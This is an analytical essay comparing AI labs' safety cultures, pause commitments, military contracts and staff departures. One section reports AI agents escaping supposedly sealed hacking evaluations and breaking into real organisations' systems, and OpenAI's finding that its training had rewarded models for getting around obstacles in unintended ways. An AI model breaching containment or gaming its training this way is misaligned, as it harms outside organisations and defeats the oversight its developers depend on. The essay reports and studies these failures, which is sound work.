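The Danish study of start-ups suggests a fairer test: whether parents and offspring have closer scores than companies in general. The four parent-offspring pairs in the table differ by 1.17 points on average, slightly more than the average of 1.00 for all 36 possible pairs of the nine companies in the index. Without xAI, which has the weakest claim to be a spin-out from OpenAI, the other three pairs differ by 1.02 on average, about the same as for all pairs.

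Four pairs can't support much of a conclusion, particularly when OpenAI and Mistral each appear twice. They do rule out the claim that working at a given lab is enough to determine how careful a founder's next lab will be. A weaker influence could easily exist without being detectable in so few pairs. The scores also describe OpenAI in 2026, whereas Anthropic's founders knew it in 2020.

The companies' purposes explain the pattern better. Anthropic's founders set out to build a safer lab. Musk reportedly wanted a less restricted model, and Mistral wanted to give people models they could download and adapt. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises this approach, because customers who run an open model can add the safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it had promised. A lack of money doesn't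 explain xAI's score either, since SpaceX's purchase of the company in February 2026 valued it at about $250 billion.

All this points towards selection. People with different aims left the same employers and built labs that matched those aims. But the index leaves out Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, which are both more clearly offshoots of OpenAI than xAI is. If they scored near 2.3, the table would give considerably more support to inheritance.

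### A score for risk culture

SaferAI's study, which first appeared in December 2025, has a culture category that averages three scores: how seriously a company's leaders speak about risk, whether it builds attention to risk into daily work, and whether staff can speak up.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Risk culture | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Speaking up | 90% | 25% | 75% |
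| Average | 63% | 20% | 58% |

Google DeepMind averaged 12% and Meta 3%. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI at first looks like strong evidence that Anthropic's founders built a different culture from the one they left, especially as the two frameworks scored almost the same overall (34% and 33%).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded only the frameworks themselves, not companies' other documents. It marked OpenAI down on speaking up because its framework doesn't promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. OpenAI makes that promise in a separate policy, and the institute gave it 10 out of 10 for it. If OpenAI had included the text in its framework and scored 90% on speaking up, as Anthropic did, its culture score would have risen from 20% to about 42%, closing roughly half the gap.

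Anthropic's 50% score for risk culture is based on its mandatory training in information security, which many companies have. xAI scored close to Anthropic partly because its framework opens with an assurance about safety. The same researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to share. These scores measure what Schein calls artifacts and espoused values, not the underlying assumptions.

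The study is more useful for comparing who has power over decisions, because the two labs made different choices there, and the difference isn't just in how much they wrote.

| Feature of the framework | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Executive responsible for risk | 75% | 0% |
| Committee that advises managers on risk | 10% | 90% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% |
| Oversight by a body outside the board | 75% | 0% |

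At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do about a model. The company's leaders can overrule the group, and a committee of directors can overrule the leaders. Anthropic relies on its chief executive, one other officer and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust receives the risk reports, though the Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether the trust or the board can veto a decision. The two arrangements don't look like copies of each other, and most of OpenAI's dates from after 2020, so Anthropic's founders could not have brought it with them.

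### Four labs weaken their pause commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with RSP 3.0, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are more demanding. Under the industry recommendations, developers should make a strong case that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For the simpler kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic itself commits to keeping or improving its existing protections. Whether it pauses now depends partly on what its competitors are doing.

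Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might achieve nothing. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. If a less careful lab releases an equally dangerous model anyway, a pause prevents little harm and Anthropic loses its place at the frontier. Holden Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, also defended the change by arguing that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. Employees have a reason to conclude that a model isn't dangerous if the opposite finding would halt the whole company.

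Anthropic had made the argument about rivals since version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024. It reserved the right to lower its protections if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. It said it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Version 3.0 made this exception central to the policy.

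Anthropic did add some checks. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in deciding to go ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the trust as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This makes it harder to use competitors as a casual excuse, but the people approving the report belong to a company that has told its investors it must keep up.

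One of the index's seven reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel urged the company to reverse it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said in the Future of Life Institute's announcement that companies used to promise safety measures to match their models' abilities, but now plan to release models "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

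That is harsher than the text of the policies, but the objection behind it is serious. When every lab measures its own risk against its rivals', each can lower its standards because the others have, and no one is responsible for the result. The argument is also weakest coming from Anthropic itself, because its founders have always said that a careful company could raise the others' standards, and rivals that copy its care can also copy its exceptions.

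SaferAI's researchers give Anthropic credit for explaining itself at length, while Google DeepMind and xAI weakened parts of their frameworks during the same study without a clear justification. In one version, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several promises, and Google DeepMind removed the names of the councils that reviewed its decisions. When a lab explains why it weakened a promise, outsiders can at least dispute its reasons, but they still lose the promise.

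### Is this convergence?

Other labs' policies also took competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its protections in response to what other developers release, provided it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its safeguards remain stronger than those developers' safeguards. In September 2025 Google DeepMind allowed itself to justify a release on the grounds that it would add little risk to what competitors had already created. The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitment, and that Meta had retreated as well.

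By June 2026 the leading labs held nearly the same position on pausing. Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow down or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause too. All of them want other well-funded labs, including those in China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. None has offered to go first or said what should trigger or end a pause.

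This is the clearest case of convergence among the labs so far. The companies wrote the influence of competition into their policies, whereas usually one has to guess at it. At Anthropic, dilution of the safety culture by new staff is a less likely cause, because the founders still run the company and one of them publicly defended the decision.

The labs still differ in some ways. Anthropic still has a designated risk officer and an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, while Google DeepMind's framework provides for neither. The labs have become most alike on the promise that would be hardest to keep. Weick and Gilfillan's groups dropped their burdensome procedures in much the same way.

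What Anthropic's founders brought from OpenAI may still have played a part. They shared OpenAI's old belief that careful people have to be at the frontier to have any influence. A lab can hold both that belief and a promise to stop for years, as long as no model forces it to choose between them. When Anthropic rewrote the RSP, it kept the belief from OpenAI and dropped the promise it had added itself.

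But the belief can't have been essential, because Meta and Google DeepMind also weakened their pledges, and their founders hadn't come from OpenAI. Competition seems to have been enough to cause the retreat, whatever the founders had learned at their previous employer.

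## What the labs did when caution was costly

By 2026 the leading labs had similar safety policies, so their decisions are better evidence of their safety cultures, especially when caution meant losing a contract, delaying a release or being embarrassed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it no choice.

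OpenAI faced many of the same choices in 2026. Google DeepMind, whose founders never worked at OpenAI, faced some of them too. If all three labs acted alike, convergence explains their behaviour better than a safety culture inherited from OpenAI does.

The known cases could easily mislead, because each became public through a company's announcement, a lawsuit or an outside evaluator's report. Labs that quietly postponed a release or skipped a test left no public record to compare. Anthropic publishes more than most of its rivals, so more of its good decisions and mistakes are known. An apparent sacrifice can also benefit a lab. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. A refusal that loses a customer may therefore help a lab recruit researchers.

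### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but it still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

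The contract was small for Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 84 times the contract's maximum value. The label was a bigger threat because it also covered contractors who build Claude into the Pentagon's systems.

The courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could do this. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The industry association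 CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

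OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI said the contract let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without the human control required by law and policy. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. The two companies named nearly the same dangers, but OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and Pentagon rules, while Anthropic wanted further prohibitions.

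All three labs had become more willing to do military work before the dispute. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Anthropic made exceptions to its terms for government agencies in mid-2024, and in November it announced it would supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. Google withdrew a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. But Anthropic set two limits on military use and kept them when the Pentagon threatened it.

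Critics consider those two points too narrow. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after the deadline. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

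Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike, if any. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare does not rule out a system that proposes targets for a person to approve, however fast that person has to work. A lab that can't find out how a customer used its model will also struggle to tell whether the customer has kept to any limits.

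Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to the same customer, so convergence can't explain Anthropic's refusal. Selection fits best. In 2017, about a year after joining OpenAI, Amodei considered quitting over a proposal to sell AGI to the nuclear powers, which suggests he already had strong views on what an AI company should sell to governments when he joined. Reaction is also possible, but the founders do not list military contracts among their reasons for leaving OpenAI.

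### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026 both companies admitted that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had reached other organisations' systems without permission. The agents did this during tests of their hacking ability, which are supposed to take place in sealed environments.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How the agents got out | They broke through the isolation | A setup mistake left them connected to the internet |
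| Earliest known warning or incident | Late May 2026 | January 2026 |
| First public disclosure | July 21 | July 30 |
| Immediate remedy | Paused some model work and delayed a release | Suspended tests that might reach the internet |

OpenAI kept testing its agents despite early warnings. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an internal team saw agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. The staff on call investigated the alarm and decided that the test did not need to stop. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later conceded that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

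The decision to carry on, made on June 27, may be the best evidence about safety culture in either company's account. It was the kind of small choice people make on an ordinary working day, with no executive watching.

Anthropic had no such warning because it had not been looking. It began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, as Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts to share with the evaluator METR. The incident dated from January, and nobody at the company had noticed it for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million transcripts, which found nothing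 else as serious.

Uber's self-driving unit made a similar mistake before the crash in Tempe. It had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Anthropic likewise kept the transcripts but didn't read them until a competitor's accident prompted it to.

Anthropic did better on disclosure. Two of the three organisations in its first announcement did not know that anyone had entered their systems until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), so it could probably have kept those two incidents quiet. It also urged other labs to search their own records. But OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity, and Anthropic could present its own case as milder. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, reports that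 the company called it a containment failure, unlike the escape of OpenAI's models. The distinction is real, although it may not have reassured the organisations whose systems Claude entered.

OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, and published its own technical report. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which may have encouraged the behaviour. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the details scary but the limits of the investigation worse.

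OpenAI's remedies disrupted its work more than Anthropic's did. It delayed the release of its new model, Astra, while it reconsidered its safety practices. In September, after an agent had escaped from a training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic at first suspended only some of its tests. OpenAI also had the more serious incident and faced more outside pressure, including a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, so its larger sacrifice doesn't prove that it cared more about safety.

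European regulators have treated the two companies much the same. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both as soon as this month. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission may have no power over it.

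Meta, whose founders have no connection with OpenAI, disclosed in the same weeks that its models had also broken into real systems during testing. Sabin does not mention a similar disclosure by Google DeepMind, which may have had no incident, not looked for one, or not disclosed one. With Meta included, convergence best explains the failures. Competing labs were testing models that were increasingly good at hacking, without containment or monitoring to match. The differences in their responses are harder to interpret because the incidents varied so much in severity.

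### How fast Anthropic was moving

Caution can also require a lab to admit something awkward about itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The worry is that models will improve faster than people can study them, so the company's reports on the speed of its own research matter a good deal.

With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

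The understatement may not have been deliberate, since research speed is hard to measure and was changing quickly. But it was convenient for a company whose policy attaches consequences to going too fast. In September Amodei had acknowledged the general problem with such reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic also redacted METR's assessment, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable safety argument, but the redactions also protect trade secrets.

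Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Under the policy, the threshold is met on either basis, but the distinction let Anthropic avoid saying that its current models had already crossed it.

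This statement is weaker evidence of candour because Anthropic made it to investors, and a company selling shares can be sued for misleading them, whatever its culture. Investors might also welcome the news, since Anthropic had told them it was aiming for research that speeds itself up.

The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which METR also took part. That investigation concerned an accident the public already knew about, whereas at Anthropic METR was checking the company's description of its everyday research. The check at Anthropic carried more risk of embarrassment, and it did embarrass the company. OpenAI has since published scores for its models on a measure of general ability that it wants all labs to share. At Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's contribution to building better AI a major factor in the lab's progress, according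 to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was open about this, but he was speaking in an interview about his own lab's success.

None of the four explanations fits this case well. Anthropic gave METR unusual access and then withheld much of what METR had learned, and either a commercial motive or a cautious one could explain almost every step.

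### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It said the model was a leap forward in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software first. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them in practice.

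The restriction closely resembles the staged release of GPT-2, which several of Anthropic's founders had worked on at OpenAI seven years earlier. OpenAI took nine months to publish the full GPT-2. After two months, on June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as the restricted one, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic's later decision cost more than OpenAI's, because OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2019, while Anthropic had paying customers its rivals wanted. As with GPT-2, the decision also brought the company a lot of attention.

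In April a restricted release was a company's decision, but by July it could just as well have been the government's, which made it harder to tell what the labs would have done by choice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, according to Lawfare's account of the new licensing system (2026).

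Of these cases, Mythos is the strongest evidence that founders bring something from their previous employer, though it supports this for a practice rather than a whole culture. People who had learned to do staged releases at OpenAI did a bigger one at Anthropic. But they had helped invent the practice, so it was theirs as much as OpenAI's.

### Two proposals on one day

On November 30, 2026, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI each published a plan for restraining AI development. Amodei's came with steps Anthropic had already taken. It had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and it was moving more than 100 staff into safety and security work, including some of its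 most senior capabilities leads. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident had forced the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic wanted the extra time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

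If all this is accurate, it is one of the more expensive voluntary steps any lab has taken. But outsiders can't easily check it, because only Anthropic knows whether it would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to prevent the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which each new model immediately starts work on its successor. Amodei calls it an experiment. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes him admitting that it is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses elsewhere in the essay, but thinks it would still help.

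The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants the race to stop altogether, was nearly speechless at how little this was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of such a loop from extremely capable AI. On that assumption, six waits of 14 days would give humanity 12 more weeks. Amodei would presumably reply that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable", as he writes in the essay, and that even two weeks give researchers time to study a model before it helps to build the next one. The promise also only slows Anthropic's plan to have AI improve AI.

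Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote more about how intelligent AI should become than about how fast it should get there. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and that a lab be required to show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future.

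As a common measure they suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gave every correct word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gave each a one-in-five chance would have a perplexity of 5. Perplexity is easy to compute and fairly hard to dispute if all labs use the same text, divide it up in the same way and keep it out of their training data. But Altman and Brockman also want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would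 happen to a lab that ignored it.

OpenAI committed to very little in its post that day, although it had already given something up by pausing in September. Anthropic made modest commitments in its essay. Both companies want rules that bind everyone, and OpenAI says openly that cautious labs would otherwise fall behind.

In an interview published a day earlier, Kavukcuoglu had credited self-improving AI, which Amodei wanted to slow down, with helping Google DeepMind launch models faster. Two labs with a common origin were asking for limits while a third, with a different origin, was celebrating its speed. This is roughly what we would expect if founders bring a safety culture from their previous employer.

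Shared trouble is a simpler and better explanation for the timing than a shared past, so this is mostly a case of convergence. OpenAI and Anthropic had both spent the summer explaining break-ins by their own agents, and both faced questions from European regulators. Google DeepMind's chief executive had said earlier in the year that he would support a pause under the right conditions, so the labs were not as far apart as two days of headlines suggest. Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied by January, which would be a harder choice than the first six weeks if its competitors have released new models by then.

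## Staff departures and what leavers report

Since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, researchers have kept moving between the leading labs. Each could bring habits from their old lab, which loses their experience. Most counts of these moves come from investors and data companies, which use public profiles to trace careers.

### Who moves where

The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, which estimated that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. It gave no head counts, so eight to one could mean 80 people against 10 or 8 against 1, and it did not separate safety researchers from other engineers. It attributed Anthropic's appeal to its researchers' autonomy, flexible working, a lack of "title politics" and the popularity of its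 model Claude with developers, and did not list safety among the reasons.

A newer count, by the British company Zeki Data, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that of those who left Google DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta drew nearly as many as Anthropic, although its AI Safety Index score is half Anthropic's, so most of these people were probably not looking for the safest lab. Five current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan other reasons for leaving, including large cash offers, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public.

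Some people have also left Anthropic, including for OpenAI. Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, became OpenAI's head of preparedness in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in August 2024 and left for Thinking Machines Lab about six months later. In November 2026, Sina's *Anthropic又一骨干投奔OpenAI，首位增长营销员工也走了* reported that the product lead of Anthropic's coding tool and its first growth marketer had both gone to OpenAI.

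These departures are few compared with the number of people the labs hire. In the table, the growth rates and the hires per departure come from Zeki, and the retention rates come from SignalFire, which bases them on what people list on LinkedIn.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | 152% | 97% | 27% |
| Time for that staff to double | 9 months | 12 months | 2.9 years |
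| People hired for each one who left | 22 (2025) | 5.7 (2025) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| New hires still there after two years | 80% | 67% | 78% |

A group that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which for Anthropic's researchers and engineers is 0.693/0.924, or nine months. At that pace, at least half of them have been there for nine months or less. Another investor, Paul Kedrosky, also put the median tenure for the whole company at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. If that is right, around half of Anthropic's staff joined after it dropped its promise to pause, in February 2026.

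Many of the newcomers are not researchers. SignalFire (2026) pooled data from six AI labs and found that their sales, marketing and design departments now resemble those of the big technology companies, while their recruiting, finance and legal departments are proportionally larger. A safety culture that began among a few dozen researchers now has to reach the staff of these departments too.

### How a one-way flow separates two labs

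Suppose that 30 of the 100 employees at a parent lab put safety first, and so do 25 of the 50 at its spin-out. If ten of the 30 move to the spin-out, the parent's share falls from 30% to 22% and the spin-out's rises from 50% to 58%. The gap grows from 20 points to 36, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything from a founder. This selection of staff by their views happens long after the founding. It makes the spin-out less like its parent, whereas inheriting the parent's culture would keep the two alike.

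The public counts do not record who cares about safety, so the case for such a flow rests on individual examples. The best is Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. Lazzaro (2024) wrote in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that his new job "sounds almost identical" to the old one. Leike announced that his team would work on supervising models that are hard for people to check, and on automating alignment research. He plainly brought a research plan from OpenAI, but his attitude to safety had already put him at odds with OpenAI's leaders, so it is hard to call that attitude OpenAI's culture.

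### Leaving or speaking up

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes how such moves affect the organisation left behind. People who dislike where an organisation is heading can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or stay and argue, which he calls voice. Exit can improve an organisation if its managers notice the loss and care about it. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have argued the hardest. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because their most demanding customers had switched to lorries and the railways could fall back on public money.

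Hirschman also considered organisations whose output affects people whether or not they belong. Unlike a passenger who escapes delays by giving up on a slow train, a researcher who leaves OpenAI still has to live with whatever it builds next. Hirschman thought such continued exposure gave members a reason to stay and fight for longer, and it may also explain why people who leave AI labs over safety so often go on criticising them.

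Joshua Achiam called Elon Musk's plans reckless at an OpenAI staff meeting, and Dario Amodei helped to give him a trophy for it. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Achiam stayed for more than five years longer, and in 2024 he took charge of a new team called Mission Alignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI broke up the team in early 2026, moved its seven members elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". (The author discloses having a partner who works at Anthropic.) Achiam resigned that summer. Hirschman, writing during the Vietnam War, worried about officials who stayed on as the government's tame dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and discount. Outsiders can't tell whether Achiam was in that position or quietly changed a good deal at OpenAI.

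### OpenAI after Superalignment

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources, which Lawfare notes was a large sacrifice for a company whose main expense is computing. Fortune, cited by Lazzaro, reported that OpenAI never delivered what it had promised. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The broken promise is stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities than most resignation letters, because the company could have used the chips for safety research and used them for something else.

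The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The team's two leaders thus gave nearly opposite verdicts within days. Sutskever's praise is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI was still asking departing staff not to disparage it.

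OpenAI folded the team into its wider research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April 2024, estimated that of about 30 people working on AGI safety, only about 16 remained by August. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) published his estimate and named eight of those who had left, including Schulman. The estimate comes from one former employee and depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar research. Obsolete's *End of an Era* later cited Goldman's article as saying that "more than half" had left, but Kokotajlo's figures imply about 14 of 30, slightly less than half.

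Hiring reduced the group's share of the staff more than resignations did. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 a year later. Thirty people out of 770 is 3.9% of the staff, and 16 out of 1,700 is 0.9%. If the 14 had left and the company had hired nobody, the share would have been 2.1%.

Kokotajlo described the exits as "people sort of individually giving up". He thought the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about AGI's risks, and he warned that what a company considers reasonable depends on what most people there think and on their incentives. When likely objectors leave, the remaining ones look more eccentric, which is how Hirschman's problem appears from inside a company. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest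 AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial.

OpenAI lost more teams and leaders over the next two years. Miles Brundage left in October 2024, and the team preparing for AGI closed. The Mission Alignment team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission rather than research how to control models, though Gizmodo suggests it was the successor to Superalignment. In July 2026 Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, left. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, then left as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice president, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

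Merging the teams might bring safety researchers closer to decisions about how to train models. But the nuclear advisers who coined the term "safety culture" wanted an independent safety unit with direct access to senior managers, and by that standard the merger was a step backwards. Some of the turnover may have had little to do with safety. Several commercial executives left around the same time, and a source told Axios that people saw the departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders (Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026)).

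### Can a careful rival improve the parent?

A more hopeful account of these moves is that if a rival's reputation for safety attracts good researchers, the parent lab has to look after safety to keep its own. Lazzaro argued in 2024 that Leike's move supported this account, since he could have worked almost anywhere and chose a lab for how it treated risk. Such pressure on the parent is how exit is supposed to work in Hirschman's scheme, and part of what Amodei means by a race to the top.

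OpenAI responded to the 2024 departures, or at least acted soon after them. It set up a board committee on safety and security that May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board. In 2026 it hired a head of preparedness from Anthropic. In early October it shelved a launch of its Astra model because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. OpenAI would hardly have shelved the launch if the departures had left it with no safety culture.

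But departures influence only managers who feel the loss, and OpenAI more than doubled its staff in the year its safety researchers were leaving. It could easily replace them in number, though not always with people who shared their convictions. Its actions in autumn 2026 also followed break-ins by its own agents and questions from regulators, which are more obvious causes than the loss of researchers two years earlier. The case for a race to the top is strongest where a lab wants a particular person with a record in safety. There are few such people, and Scandinaro was evidently one of them.

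### Leaving for organisations that sell no models

Some former lab staff have gone to organisations that don't train large models for sale. The best known are the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, and METR, founded by Beth Barnes. Both founders came from OpenAI. In June 2026, former lab staff went to Sequent Research, and in September researchers left Anthropic and Google for METR.

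ARC is a useful comparison with Anthropic because their founders left OpenAI at about the same time. Both groups had worked on safety there, and Christiano and Amodei had developed training from human feedback together. What they learned at OpenAI can't explain why, within two years, ARC was studying and testing models while Anthropic was selling them.

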